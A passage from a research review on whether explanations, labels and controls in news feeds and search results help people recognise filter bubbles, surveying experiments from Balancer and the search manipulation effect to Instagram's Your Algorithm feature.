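| Sees no description | Votes only | Buttons for "more", "less", "further left" and "further right", with no current values |
| Sees a description | The slider page with the sliders locked | The working slider page |

Comparing the locked sliders with votes alone would isolate the effect of the display, and comparing the buttons with votes alone would isolate the effect of control. The fourth group would show whether display and control together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as most designers hope.

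People with controls end up with different articles, so they might judge their selection more accurately only because it has become easier to judge. The researchers could avoid this by pairing participants and giving each person without controls the same articles as a partner with controls. They could then ask everyone what share of the articles took each viewpoint and compare the answers with the recorded shares.

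The experiment would also have to be larger. With 51 people in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, which is fairly large. To detect a joint effect that exceeds the sum of the two separate effects by half a standard deviation, each of the four groups would need about 125 people, or 500 in all. Testing topics and viewpoints as separate displays would require more people.

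The closest existing study, *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012), is nearly a decade older than the slider experiment. The researchers gave 267 American Facebook users ten music recommendations based on what their friends liked. Participants first adjusted the weights of bands they liked, adjusted the weights of their friends, or did neither. They then saw either a plain list of recommendations or a graph linking each one to the friends and bands behind it. The researchers assigned the two stages independently, so they could measure the effect of each separately.

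The graph and the controls each made the system seem easier to understand, and their effects were additive. Weighting friends raised perceived understanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Weighting bands raised it by 0.39, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People who found the system easier to understand also felt more in control, and those who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied. However, the questions measured whether the process seemed clear, not whether people could describe it correctly, and none measured how varied the recommendations were.

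People who saw the graph reported that they already knew more of the recommended bands, although the graph had no influence on which bands the system recommended. Seeing a friend's name may have reminded them of an album that the friend had played. Knijnenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility that people felt they ought to know a band all their friends liked. A display can thus change what people report about a selection without making the report more accurate.

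The design was clean, but it had people use the controls before they saw the graph. Nobody could therefore discover something in the graph and then act on it, which is the whole idea behind showing people their bubble.

More recent experiments conflict on whether a display alone makes people feel more capable. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) tested different levels of transparency and control on 161 people. Transparency alone did not give them a sense of agency, and may have made them feel more powerless than unexplained recommendations did. Adding controls helped, particularly when the controls directly affected the recommendations. *Explaining recommendations in an interactive hybrid social recommender*, a study of 33 people by Tsai and Brusilovsky, found that explanations made an already interactive system seem easier to explain but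 harder to control. Perhaps an explanation makes people notice influences that they cannot change. In the music study, by contrast, the graph mostly pointed to friends the participants knew.

Controls can also affect people regardless of what they change. To test this, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave some of their 762 American participants a slider that was supposed to filter tweets by popularity but actually selected them at random. Others had a working slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. People who used the fake slider probably felt slightly more in control, with the estimated chance of a high rating rising from 8 to 12 per cent. The effect on satisfaction was tiny, much smaller than in an earlier study of the same idea. *Experiments offering social media users the choice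 to avoid toxic political content* (2026) isolates the offer of control by having people evaluate identical posts. If the news experiment had included a group with fake sliders, it would have shown how much of the participants' movement came from a real preference and how much from fiddling with the controls.

Most newer designs combine transparency with control. In a study of 63 people, Kunkel and colleagues compared two ways for readers to see and change their interest profile, a treemap and a page of sliders. Both scored well for transparency, and the treemap gave people a stronger sense of control. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with coloured icons for the data behind each video, sliders for how much each kind of data should count, and a diary of how past actions had changed the recommendations.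 Participants said these features helped them understand personalisation and addressed their worries about narrow feeds. Interviews about a mock-up can suggest what people would like, but they can't show whether people would judge their own feeds more accurately.

No published study seems to have varied the display and the controls separately and checked whether people recognised how narrow their selection was. Such an experiment would ideally run inside a working news service. *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation*, a review of the field, points out that researchers have rarely evaluated such interfaces in live systems and calls for more realistic studies.

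The effects would probably be smaller in real use, because the slider experiment showed people its page every five articles. Only about 30 per cent of participants in the main study by Hsu and colleagues used the slider, although it sat beside the feed. A live trial would therefore have to report results for everyone offered the display, including people who never opened it.

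## Do written explanations and labels help people judge a ranked list?

Written explanations don't let people change the ranking, so experiments with them can test transparency without user control. They are also the easiest form of the remedy to add, because a platform can include a paragraph or a label without redesigning its feed. General descriptions seem to teach people about the software without helping them much to judge its results. Labels on individual search results have had clearer effects, but those labels named viewpoints rather than topics.

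### Explaining Facebook's feed in words

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) compared several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. Notes on the paper at jzhao.xyz describe two of them. A "How" explanation covers the system's reasoning and the data it uses. A "Why" explanation gives the motives behind the system and justifies its results without disclosing how it works. A "How" explanation might be that Facebook counts comments on a friend's posts, and a "Why" explanation might be that Facebook wants people to see the stories that matter most to them.

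All the explanations made participants more aware of how News Feed works and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less effective for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently.

This pattern is plausible because someone who learns that Facebook counts comments can conclude that the feed favours certain friends, and that commenting less would change it. To judge whether the posts were well chosen, they would also need to know which posts were available, and a description of the method doesn't include them. The remedy depends on people recognising a filter bubble, which means judging the feed's output, and written explanations seem to help least with that. Even the improved judgements of bias are hard to evaluate, because nobody outside Facebook knew how biased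 any participant's feed was.

The legal article *Know you algorithm* argues that it is especially important for media organisations to tell people how personalisation affects their news diet, and that explanations of single decisions face practical and normative barriers.

People also have to read an explanation for it to help. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) compared two methods of generating reasons for recommended articles in a live news service and found no significant difference in how much people read. Both groups could see reasons, so the comparison does not show what would happen without any. Users who saw any reasons saw fewer than two on average, so a large effect was unlikely. The Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted short, non-technical reasons, and wanted them most when a recommendation was unfamiliar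 or did not match their expectations. People may therefore want reasons less in a filter bubble, where most posts match their expectations.

### The search engine manipulation effect

Researchers can test people's judgement more strictly with a mock search engine, because they build the ranking themselves and know exactly how biased it is. Most such experiments concern the search engine manipulation effect, in which people shift their opinions towards the view that ranks highest. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, the five original experiments had 4,556 participants in the United States and India.

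These percentages are easy to misread. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, notes that Epstein has also publicised a figure of 80 per cent, which applies only to some demographic groups. The measure itself is a relative increase:

Effect = (votes for the favoured candidate after the search − votes before) ÷ votes before

If 50 of 100 people prefer a candidate before searching and 70 do afterwards, the effect is 40 per cent, although the candidate gained only 20 percentage points.

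Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether warnings reduce the effect. They gave 3,600 people, mostly Americans, a search engine with 30 real web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals in the 2015 British election. A third of the participants saw the pages ranked from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, another third saw the reverse order, and the rest saw the two sides alternate. Everyone could reach all 30 pages and had up to 15 minutes.

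The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of three displays. Some saw no warning. Some saw a banner saying that the ranking favoured one candidate, and which one. The others saw the banner and a label beside each result showing whom it favoured. (People with the alternating order were told that their ranking did not appear biased.) Among people with a biased ranking, the results were:

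| | No warning | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| People who mentioned the bias afterwards | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Increase in votes among people who mentioned it | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Increase in votes among people who did not | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

To measure awareness, the team asked whether anything about the search results had bothered people, and looked for words such as "biased" or "skewed" in their answers. They avoided asking about bias directly because the question could have suggested the answer. But this measure misses anyone who noticed the bias and didn't mind it. Nearly four in five people shown the banner never mentioned the bias, although the banner pointed it out.

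The banner told people that the order was biased, and adding labels also showed them where to find the other side. The labels further reduced the effect on votes, but did not significantly increase the number of people who mentioned the bias. With the banner alone, the pattern of clicks did not differ significantly from that without a warning. With labels, clicks and reading time rose sharply around the sixteenth result, where the ranking switched to the other candidate.

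Noticing a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. Among people who saw no warning, the few who mentioned the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else. This pattern did not recur among people who saw a warning. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports the same larger shift among the 8.6 per cent who noticed the bias in one of the original experiments, and suggests that people may have too much faith in what computers produce. But those who noticed were not a random group, and something else about them may explain the difference.

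The warnings may also have made some people suspicious rather than better informed. More people turned against the favoured candidate when they saw labels than when they saw no warning. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people resist when they notice an attempt to persuade them. Most participants were also choosing between politicians from another country, and rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10, so they had few firm opinions. Alternating the order of the results worked better than warning people about the ranking, and was the only method that prevented the effect completely.

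### Does the order persuade people, or only decide what they read?

In those experiments, the first page of a biased ranking contained only one side. People may have drifted towards that side because it came first, or simply because they read more of it. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They recruited 364 people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten results, five on each side. The most biased lists put all five results from one side first, the least biased mixed the two sides, and a third version was in between.

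Seventy per cent of participants changed their attitude by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average change did not differ significantly across the three levels of bias. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it did.

This result is limited because the main test measured the size of each attitude change but ignored its direction. The manipulation effect is a shift towards the top-ranked view, but the test counted a one-point shift towards that view the same as a one-point shift away from it. When the researchers looked at direction in the most biased lists, attitudes had risen by 0.50 points on average if supporting results came first and fallen by 0.17 if opposing results did. This fits the effect that the main test did not find, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so it is only a hint. Participants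 were also spread very unevenly across topics, with 209 answering about obesity and only nine about zoos.

Other unplanned analyses suggest that order matters because it affects what people read. Participants opened 2.3 results on average. In the most biased lists, about 70 per cent of the results they opened came from the favoured side. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, which side came first made no difference. If this is right, a label can reduce the drift by changing which results people open.

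Draws and colleagues also asked people how diverse the results were. The ratings were practically the same at all three levels of bias, and the team concluded that people had not perceived the differences. But every list contained five results on each side, so anyone who judged the whole page was right to give the same rating at each level. Participants may have misjudged how varied their own reading was, but the question was about the search results.

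### Labelling the viewpoint of each result

*Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested viewpoint labels on 203 people with strong opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group saw a coloured label on each result ("against", "neutral" or "in favor") and an overview of all the labels at the side of the page. A third group also saw highlights on the words that contributed most to each label.

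The researchers measured the diversity of the results people opened with the entropy sum described earlier, but did not divide it by its maximum (1.10 for three categories). When the ranking was balanced, the average was 0.24 without labels and between 0.55 and 0.63 with them. When the ranking was biased, the average rose from about 0.52 without labels to 0.64 with them. The display had a clear overall effect (p < 0.001). The highlighted words had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels, so people apparently used a result's viewpoint but not the software's reasons for assigning it.

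However, the measure probably exaggerates the benefit. The first four results in the balanced ranking were neutral, and people without labels mostly opened those. People with labels opened fewer neutral pages and more one-sided ones. A neutral page could give equally many arguments for each side, yet a person who read three such pages would score 0, while a person who read one page for school uniforms and one against would score 0.69. The measure also doesn't capture whether people read more of what they disagreed with. A supporter of uniforms gets the same score for opening a neutral page and a page in favour as for opening a neutral page and a page against.

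The labels had no detectable effect on how much people's opinions changed. The team did not measure awareness of bias and told everyone in advance that the results might be biased, so the experiment does not show whether labels make people more aware of it. At least one participant noticed the bias and complained that "it was not an impartial search result".

Labels in everyday use would also be less accurate than those in the study by Wu and colleagues, who showed people only results that their software had classified correctly. In testing, the software scored 0.72 on a measure of accuracy (macro F1) where 1 is perfect, so a live search engine would sometimes label an article as supporting something it opposed.

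### Asking people to design the warning

In *Towards improving user awareness of search engine biases*, Paramita, Kasinidou and colleagues (2023) asked users what a news search engine should do to make people aware of bias. In online workshops, 18 students at universities in Israel, Italy and Cyprus sketched designs. The researchers turned eight of these into clickable mock-ups that looked like Google. Four displayed information about bias in the results, and the other four reordered them.

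First, 47 master's students in Sheffield listed what they liked and disliked about each mock-up. Then 132 people, most of them students with a background in computer science, evaluated the two general approaches. Some answered in groups, so there were 85 responses. The researchers concluded that both approaches were important, and that a news search engine should inform people about possible biases and give them access to alternative results.

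The study is evidence about what people want, but it doesn't show whether the designs work. The team wrote the search results by hand and told participants in the first evaluation to judge the features, not the accuracy of the information. Participants had also just heard a lecture on bias in search engines, so they already knew what the mock-ups were supposed to teach. Testing the designs properly would require people who had not heard the lecture and results from a working search engine that varied in bias.

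The preference for both approaches fits the experiment on Cameron and Miliband, where labels reduced the manipulation effect partly because the list also included the other candidate's pages and people could go to them.

### What topic labels would have told people

Topic labels would have been almost useless in these experiments. An accurate label for all 30 results about the British election would have been "UK politics", so people would have seen the same labels whether their ranking favoured Cameron or Miliband. They could not have learned from the labels that the ranking was biased, or that the other side began at the sixteenth result. Labels would have been just as unhelpful for the ten results about obesity in the Delft experiment, whether the two sides were mixed or separate.

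Narrower topic labels can give readers some of the information that viewpoint labels give. Articles about zoos might be labelled "species conservation" or "animal cruelty", and a reader who saw only the first label could guess that something was missing. But this works only when the two sides talk about different things. Two articles about whether zoos save endangered species can have the same narrow topic and reach opposite conclusions.

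The search experiments support labelling viewpoints, but they couldn't test whether topic labels help people notice a narrow range of topics, such as when four-fifths of a feed is about cooking. A page of search results has one topic because the person asked for it. No published experiment seems to have compared topic labels and viewpoint labels on the same feed. A simple experiment would show one group topic labels, another group viewpoint labels and a third group neither, then compare how accurately each group judged its feed.

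### From search results to feeds

A search begins with a question, which helps to define what a complete answer would include. Rieger (2024), in *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics*, gives the example of two people looking up cow's milk, one asking about its benefits and the other asking whether we should drink it. The second person can reasonably expect arguments on both sides and may notice if one side is missing. People open a feed without asking a question. Before software can label a post "against", someone has to decide what claim the post is about, and some posts, such as wedding photographs, aren't about any claim. Broader labels such as "left" and "right" would fit more posts but would miss disagreements within each side.

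The search experiments also included results from the opposing side, starting at the sixteenth, but a feed may contain very few. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, found that conservative posts were rare in the feeds of the Democrats they studied on X. Labels would show these users that a long run of posts came from one side, which might well help them notice the bubble, but they couldn't scroll down to where the other side's posts begin.

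Labels may have less influence on what people read in a feed than on a search page. On a search page, people see a title, a short extract and perhaps a label before deciding whether to open a result. Many posts in a feed appear in full, so a person may finish reading one before noticing its label.

The search experiments also differ from filter bubbles in the direction of the bias. Epstein and colleagues and Draws and colleagues both assigned the favoured side at random, and Wu and colleagues' biased rankings put views that participants opposed at the top. A filter bubble puts views that people already hold at the top. People who agree with the first ten posts have less reason to look for the other side, and may take a label that says "liberal" or "conservative" as a recommendation. The search experiments can't show how people respond to a warning about a ranking that matches their views.

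People may trust the top of a feed less than the top of a search page, because feeds don't train them to trust whatever comes first. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes the strength of the search effect to this daily training, since most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer appears at the top. But *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* describes a large influence from biased messages that Twitter could send to selected users, so the problem is probably not confined to search.

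Even so, the search experiments offer some guidance on displaying explanations. *Behind the Feed* (2026) proposes classifying the cues that social media users see by where they appear, how much effort they require, how specific they are, and what people can do with them. By these criteria, the labels on search results were well designed. They appeared beside each result, required no click, described that particular result, and helped people decide what to open next. A general text about how News Feed works, by contrast, doesn't describe any particular post. Epstein and colleagues cite a similar finding from an experiment on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless people also received clear factual information.

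The closest recent test on a real feed concerns choice more than explanation. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook that used a simple interface to prompt people to choose their news actively. The interface persistently reduced the partisan slant of the news they got on Facebook. Combining it with information substantially improved the reliability of that news. People's news also came closer to what they had said they wanted, and the experiment affected what they read outside Facebook. Unlike the search studies, it involved people's own feeds and lasted long enough to show persistent effects. But the interface prompted people to make a choice they might otherwise never have considered, so the experiment does not show that merely reading why a post was there would have led them to make the same choice.

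## Once people notice the bubble, do they read differently?

Few experiments have tracked whether people read differently after recognising that their selection is narrow. The best-known one tested Balancer, a browser extension with a tilting stick figure, during people's everyday news reading.

### Showing people the balance of their reading

*Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (Munson, Lee and Resnick, 2013) describes two attempts. The first extension covered only Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote on stories. Of the 178 people who installed it, only six read enough stories in three months to complete the experiment.

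The second version counted visits to any site on a long list of news sources, each scored for its political leaning. The extension averaged the scores of the sites a person visited and put the result on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 11 (liberal), with 6 as neutral. The figure on the tightrope leaned further as the average moved away from 6. People below 5 or above 7 also got links to neutral sites or to sites from the other side. The team chose a tightrope walker over a bar chart because a wobbling figure suggests that people ought to balance their reading, as well as showing them what they have read.

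The University of Washington's *Browser plugin helps people balance their political news reading habits* (2012) promoted the extension to voters in the weeks before that year's presidential election. By 18 November, 990 people had installed it and completed a short questionnaire. Nobody paid them. Most were men, and on average they leaned left. Some saw the figure immediately, while a control group saw only a countdown to the day, four weeks later, when theirs would appear. The team then compared each person's browsing in the 28 days before and after installation. Negative numbers are shifts towards conservative sites:

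| Reading before installation | Change without feedback | Change with feedback | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned liberal | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.015 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 | 0.218 |
| Leaned conservative | +0.83 | +0.99 | 0.67 |

Among people whose reading leaned liberal, the feedback moved the average by an extra 0.13 points. For a typical member of this group, who made 187 visits to listed sites in four weeks, that amounts to about four more visits a month to a strongly conservative site such as Fox News, or 20 more to a neutral one such as ABC News. Most people hardly changed what they read, though a minority changed it a lot.

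People whose reading leaned conservative moved much further towards the centre, but so did those who had seen no feedback. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because an unusually conservative month of reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The end of the election campaign may also have changed what people read. Those who saw the figure moved an extra 0.16 points, but this could easily be chance, since the comparison included only about 40 people. The abstract reports an effect of one to two extra visits a week to opposing sites, or five to ten to centrist ones. The upper end of each range matches this group, so only the lower end has statistical support.

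This doesn't show that conservatives respond less to feedback than liberals do. Before installing Balancer, the conservatives in the sample had read less news from their own side than the liberals had from theirs. But Munson and colleagues point out that many of the outlets that publicised Balancer had left-leaning audiences, so the conservatives who heard of it were probably unusually open to the other side.

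The experiment is valuable because it recorded what people did on their own computers over several weeks. It is less useful for learning whether they recognized an imbalance, because the team never asked them how balanced they thought their reading was. People whose reading changed may have discovered an imbalance, followed the links, or treated the tightrope walker as a game, a possibility the team had foreseen. Balancer also counted sites rather than articles, and could not separate people's own habits from the effect of an algorithm.

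### Choosing from the top of the list

Balancer's users could at least see the pattern they were supposed to correct, but people rarely notice how much a post's position affects them. In *The Ranking Effect*, 585 American Reddit users looked at screenshots of r/popular, each with ten posts, and picked one to three posts they wanted to read more about. Each person did this for three sets of posts. The researchers rotated the order, so the same post was at the top for some people and further down for others.

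A post in the lower half of the list had about 40 per cent lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top. The difference sounds larger in odds than it is, since the published counts imply that people chose the first post about 36 per cent of the time and the tenth about 24 per cent. Still, moving a post from the lower half to the top raised its odds by about two-thirds, more than the 40 per cent increase when a post was on a topic the person had said they liked.

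People chose the top posts more often, but position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post. When the researchers asked how they had chosen, 94 per cent named the content of the posts and only 4.6 per cent (27 people) named where the posts appeared.

*The Ranking Effect* leaves open whether knowing about the ranking could undo the effect of a post's position, but suggests notes such as "this post appears because it received high engagement". Whether such notes would help depends on why position matters. Someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three interesting posts will favour early posts, even though they chose each one for its content. This happens because they paid less attention to the posts further down, not because they made an error of judgement that an explanation could correct. A note on the first post would not change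 how much attention they gave the later ones.

The search experiments suggest that knowledge would help a little. In the experiment about Cameron and Miliband, warnings reduced the influence of a biased order, but only alternating the two sides removed it. A simple test for feeds would be to tell half the participants that the order of the posts is arbitrary, as it was in the Reddit experiment. If those participants still favoured the top posts, knowledge alone would not be enough. Platforms could also shuffle the first few posts, as *The Ranking Effect* proposes, which would spread attention more evenly even among people who know nothing about ranking.

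### Can a better order soften opinions?

Some researchers hope to use the order of articles to reduce polarisation, meaning the distance between people's opinions or their dislike of the other side. Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda tested this with 100 people recruited online in *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*. Everyone read the same five articles, but in different orders. GPT-4 had written the articles to range from strong support for gun ownership to strong support for gun control. Depending on their initial opinion, some people alternated between the two sides, some read opposing articles placed between agreeable ones, and others moved gradually from one extreme to the other. A comparison group read the articles in a mixed order that ignored their opinions.

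Before and after reading, people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (total gun freedom) to 100 (strict gun control). They also rated how moral and open-minded each side's supporters were, and how comfortable they would be having one as a friend, colleague or relative. No order produced a detectable change in opinions or feelings, and none did better than the mixed order.

The experiment could have detected only a very large effect. After the team excluded ten people who failed comprehension questions, the seven groups ranged from one to 29 people. Even a comparison between the largest group and the 12 people who read the mixed order would usually have missed a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Sergaš and colleagues therefore call the comparisons exploratory and warn against concluding that ranking cannot reduce polarisation.

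The design also removed what is probably the main way that order affects people. On Reddit and in the search experiments, people read only some of the items, and the order influenced which ones. Here, everyone had to read all five articles and answer a question about each, so the experiment tested only whether the sequence mattered. Because it lasted a single session, it could show only how people react to something they have just read, not what happens when a feed offers them a different mix every day for a year while they also talk to friends and follow the news elsewhere.

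Polarisation is also a poor measure of whether people read differently. Someone may start reading the other side's arguments and understand them better without changing their own opinions. Some people may even become more extreme. Munson and colleagues note that balanced news sometimes has this effect, and Sergaš and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarisation among some users. A study of the remedy should therefore measure what people read separately from what they think.

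### Why people may keep a narrow feed

According to the research Munson and colleagues review, people tend to prefer information that supports their opinions, partly because contrary information is uncomfortable. The preference weakens when people are curious, expect the information to be useful, or feel they ought to be fair. It also varies from person to person. In an earlier experiment by Munson and Resnick, some readers preferred news they agreed with, while others preferred a mixture. Researchers call the first group challenge-averse and the second diversity-seeking.

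The same display could affect these two groups in opposite ways. A diversity-seeking reader who learns that four in five of her articles take her side has a reason to look elsewhere, while a challenge-averse reader may conclude from the same chart that the feed is working well. The Balancer team could not predict how readers would respond, since personality, ideology, gender and age all failed to explain who changed their reading after seeing the tightrope walker.

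Challenge-averse readers may be easier to reach than their name suggests. *Resisting Political Fragmentation on the Internet* argues from earlier research that people crave agreement more than they avoid disagreement. If so, these readers may accept some opposing articles as long as their feed still contains plenty they agree with. A designer could then add a few opposing articles that are useful or intriguing.

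Other people narrow their feeds because they want a rest. In the Reddit experiment, the researchers showed each person a post they had skipped and asked why. Twenty-four people wrote that they were tired of politics, so they already knew what they were avoiding. Someone who reads a newspaper every morning may reasonably want only cooking and football in the evening, and a chart showing no politics in their feed would just confirm that they had got what they wanted.

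Whether the remedy has failed such people depends on its purpose. If the purpose is informed choice, it has worked for a person who sees the bubble clearly and keeps it. Munson and colleagues also want people to encounter opposing views. They argue that this helps societies make better decisions, and that people accept political defeats more easily when they know how many others disagree with them. On this view, a reader who is content in her bubble leaves everyone else worse off, even if she knows she is in it. The two purposes also require different measurements. Balancer may have informed many people without changing what they read, but the experiment recorded only changes in reading, so it would have counted them all as failures.

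### What users ask for

Users' priorities differ from those of many researchers. In *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, 30 social media users sorted questions about recommendation algorithms by importance and sketched the kind of report they would like from platforms. They accepted that software would hide some posts and were not very worried about it. They cared more about why they saw the posts they did, what data the platform collected or inferred about them, where else that data went, and what they could change. They had little interest in technical details and did not want to hear about the platforms' goals, because they assumed the goal was to make money.

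This weakens the case for displays like FeedVis and the bubble map, which focus on what is missing. But the participants were answering a general question about hidden posts, and the people in Illinois had not worried much about hidden posts either until they found that some came from close friends and relatives.

Sixteen of the 30 participants returned to try four mock-ups based on their ideas. The first summarised their activity on an imaginary platform, and the second listed what the platform had inferred about them. The third let them change the data about a person and watch the recommendations change. The fourth showed which data entered and left the platform, and let them drag items to stop the platform sharing them. People liked the graphics and controls and tended to skip the written explanation of the algorithm. A couple thought the third mock-up could reveal echo chambers, because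 it let them see what a friend with different politics or religion would see, though one expected to play with it only once.

*'Transparency is Meant for Control' and Vice Versa* (Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about news recommenders after two design workshops and an evaluation of mock-ups. Participants found explanations frustrating when they could not change anything, but they could not tell what the controls did without some explanation.

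These are good reasons to offer explanation and user control together, but both studies recorded what people said about mock-ups, and people may act differently with real controls. In the slider experiment, people had both a description and controls, and the diversity of viewpoints in their news still fell. Controls also take work to use. Some participants in Luria's study wanted a single button or switch so that they would not have to adjust every kind of data separately, and Storms and colleagues describe a similar tension between control and convenience.

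### Feeds built from stated aims

A language model can do some of that work. With *Bonsai*, the feed builder for Bluesky, users describe the feed they want in ordinary words. The model turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, and users can edit both. Liking a post or lingering on it afterwards doesn't change the preferences they set. Several participants were relieved that they could like a friend's post without worrying about getting more of the same.

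Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Seven annotators checked samples from 14 of these feeds and judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant to what the user had asked for. They thought 7 per cent should have been excluded.

Participants used the system both to widen and to narrow their feeds. One received articles from newspapers they did not usually follow, and another saw posts from people they would never have come across otherwise. But 15 of the 36 feeds included instructions to remove or reduce something, such as politics, sad news or arguments. One person asked for trustworthy and neutral sources, then added, "I don't want conservative outlets". That feed would be closer to an echo chamber than a filter bubble, because the person chose the restriction.

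People can hardly overlook a restriction they typed themselves, so writing one may be a way of recognizing the bubble. One participant thought they were always creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds too, but said that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules." This discomfort might lead some people to ask for more variety and others to avoid writing the rule down. The researchers did not measure exposure diversity before and after, so it is unknown whether the new feeds were broader or narrower than the old ones.

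The effort put many participants off. Four kept refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control," one participant said. Those who had built custom feeds with older tools were more willing to persist. The volunteers were mostly academics who already used Bluesky, so the general public would probably put in less effort. People may also put less effort into the topic controls that large platforms have begun to offer.

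Participants also wanted better explanations. They could usually connect a post to one of their stated preferences, but not to the source it had come from, so they did not know which source to remove when an unwanted post appeared. An explanation would have been clearly useful here, because people already wanted to change the feed and were able to.

### Suggesting unfamiliar topics

A feed builder helps only people who can say what they want, and most of the Chinese app users whom Xie and Qi interviewed could not. Their system, Red-Rec, starts by offering suggestions. After a person has scrolled through about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it shows a summary of the feed (for example, 75 per cent food and fashion) and several options, such as more travel, less food or a surprise. Users get at most one follow-up question. Red-Rec then replaces 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh,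 so the feed changes gradually.

Xie and Qi tested this on 28 people, again with feeds they had deliberately made narrow. Everyone first used a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Then half of them used Red-Rec, and the other half used a chat assistant that ran on the same language model but waited for them to write something. Each person had 15 minutes with each version:

| | Plain feed | Search box | Chat assistant | Red-Rec |
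|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed, out of 14 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds until the first post from a rare category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |

Half of the chat group did not open the chat in the first five minutes, and four of them later said they hadn't known what to say. Most people with Red-Rec typed nothing. They felt no less in control than the chat group, even though the software had started the exchange. One participant already knew the feed was repetitive, but said the 75 per cent figure "made it concrete" and that they then knew what to change.

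In this experiment, people changed the feed within minutes of seeing a summary of it. It is not clear how much the summary contributed, because Xie and Qi did not test it without the options, or the options without it. The options alone might have worked just as well. The increase in categories was also partly a result of the design, since the software added new kinds of posts as soon as someone clicked. People did look at the new posts for about twice as long as the original ones (4.8 seconds against 2.3), so they were not just scrolling past them. But they could have been responding to the novelty, and a single session cannot show whether their interest would last. The narrow feeds were also not their own, so they had no attachment to what they gave up.

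The timing of the summary may matter as much as its content. Nine of the twelve people in the earlier interviews preferred to see comments after several minutes of browsing, rather than only on request or after every refresh. Comments that appear without a request could reach people who see nothing wrong with their feed and so would never open an explanation.

Red-Rec widened the range of topics, which is probably easier than widening the range of viewpoints. A person who likes food posts loses little by looking at a few about travel, whereas a committed liberal may find conservative posts unpleasant. Balancer, which concerned viewpoints, had a much smaller effect, although the two studies measured different things over very different periods. A political version of Red-Rec might tell a liberal reader that most of the housing posts she sees come from the left, and offer some by conservatives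 who have worked on the problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would click on those posts.

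## What do platforms tell users today, and what does the law require?

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature now shows people a summary of their interests, much as Red-Rec did for Xie and Qi's participants. Meta, which owns Instagram, has since brought the feature to Facebook. European Union law requires large platforms to describe their ranking in general terms and to offer a feed that ignores the person's profile. A platform can do both without telling people which topics shape their own feeds, so the law did not require Meta to build Your Algorithm.

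### Your Algorithm, step by step

Meta's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) announced a Facebook panel called "Why am I seeing this post?" for posts from friends, Pages and groups, and said this was the first time the app itself had included information on how ranking works. The panel explained one post at a time, whereas Your Algorithm starts with the person's interests as a whole.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated twice) describes a tool that shows users which topics influence their recommendations. Users open it by tapping an icon of two lines with hearts in the top corner of Reels, the short-video section, or Explore, the page for discovering new posts. They see a language model's summary of their topics and can ask for more or less of one, or type in a new one. Instagram labels posts it recommends because of these interests,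 for example "From Running" or "From Street Style", and users can tap the label to see more posts of that kind or return to the settings. They can also share their list of interests with their followers.

Meta introduced the feature in stages:

| Date | Where it became available |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Instagram Reels, in the United States |
| 15 April 2026 | Instagram Explore, worldwide in English |
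| 10 June 2026 | Instagram's main feed, worldwide in English |
| October 2026 | Facebook's Feed and Reels |

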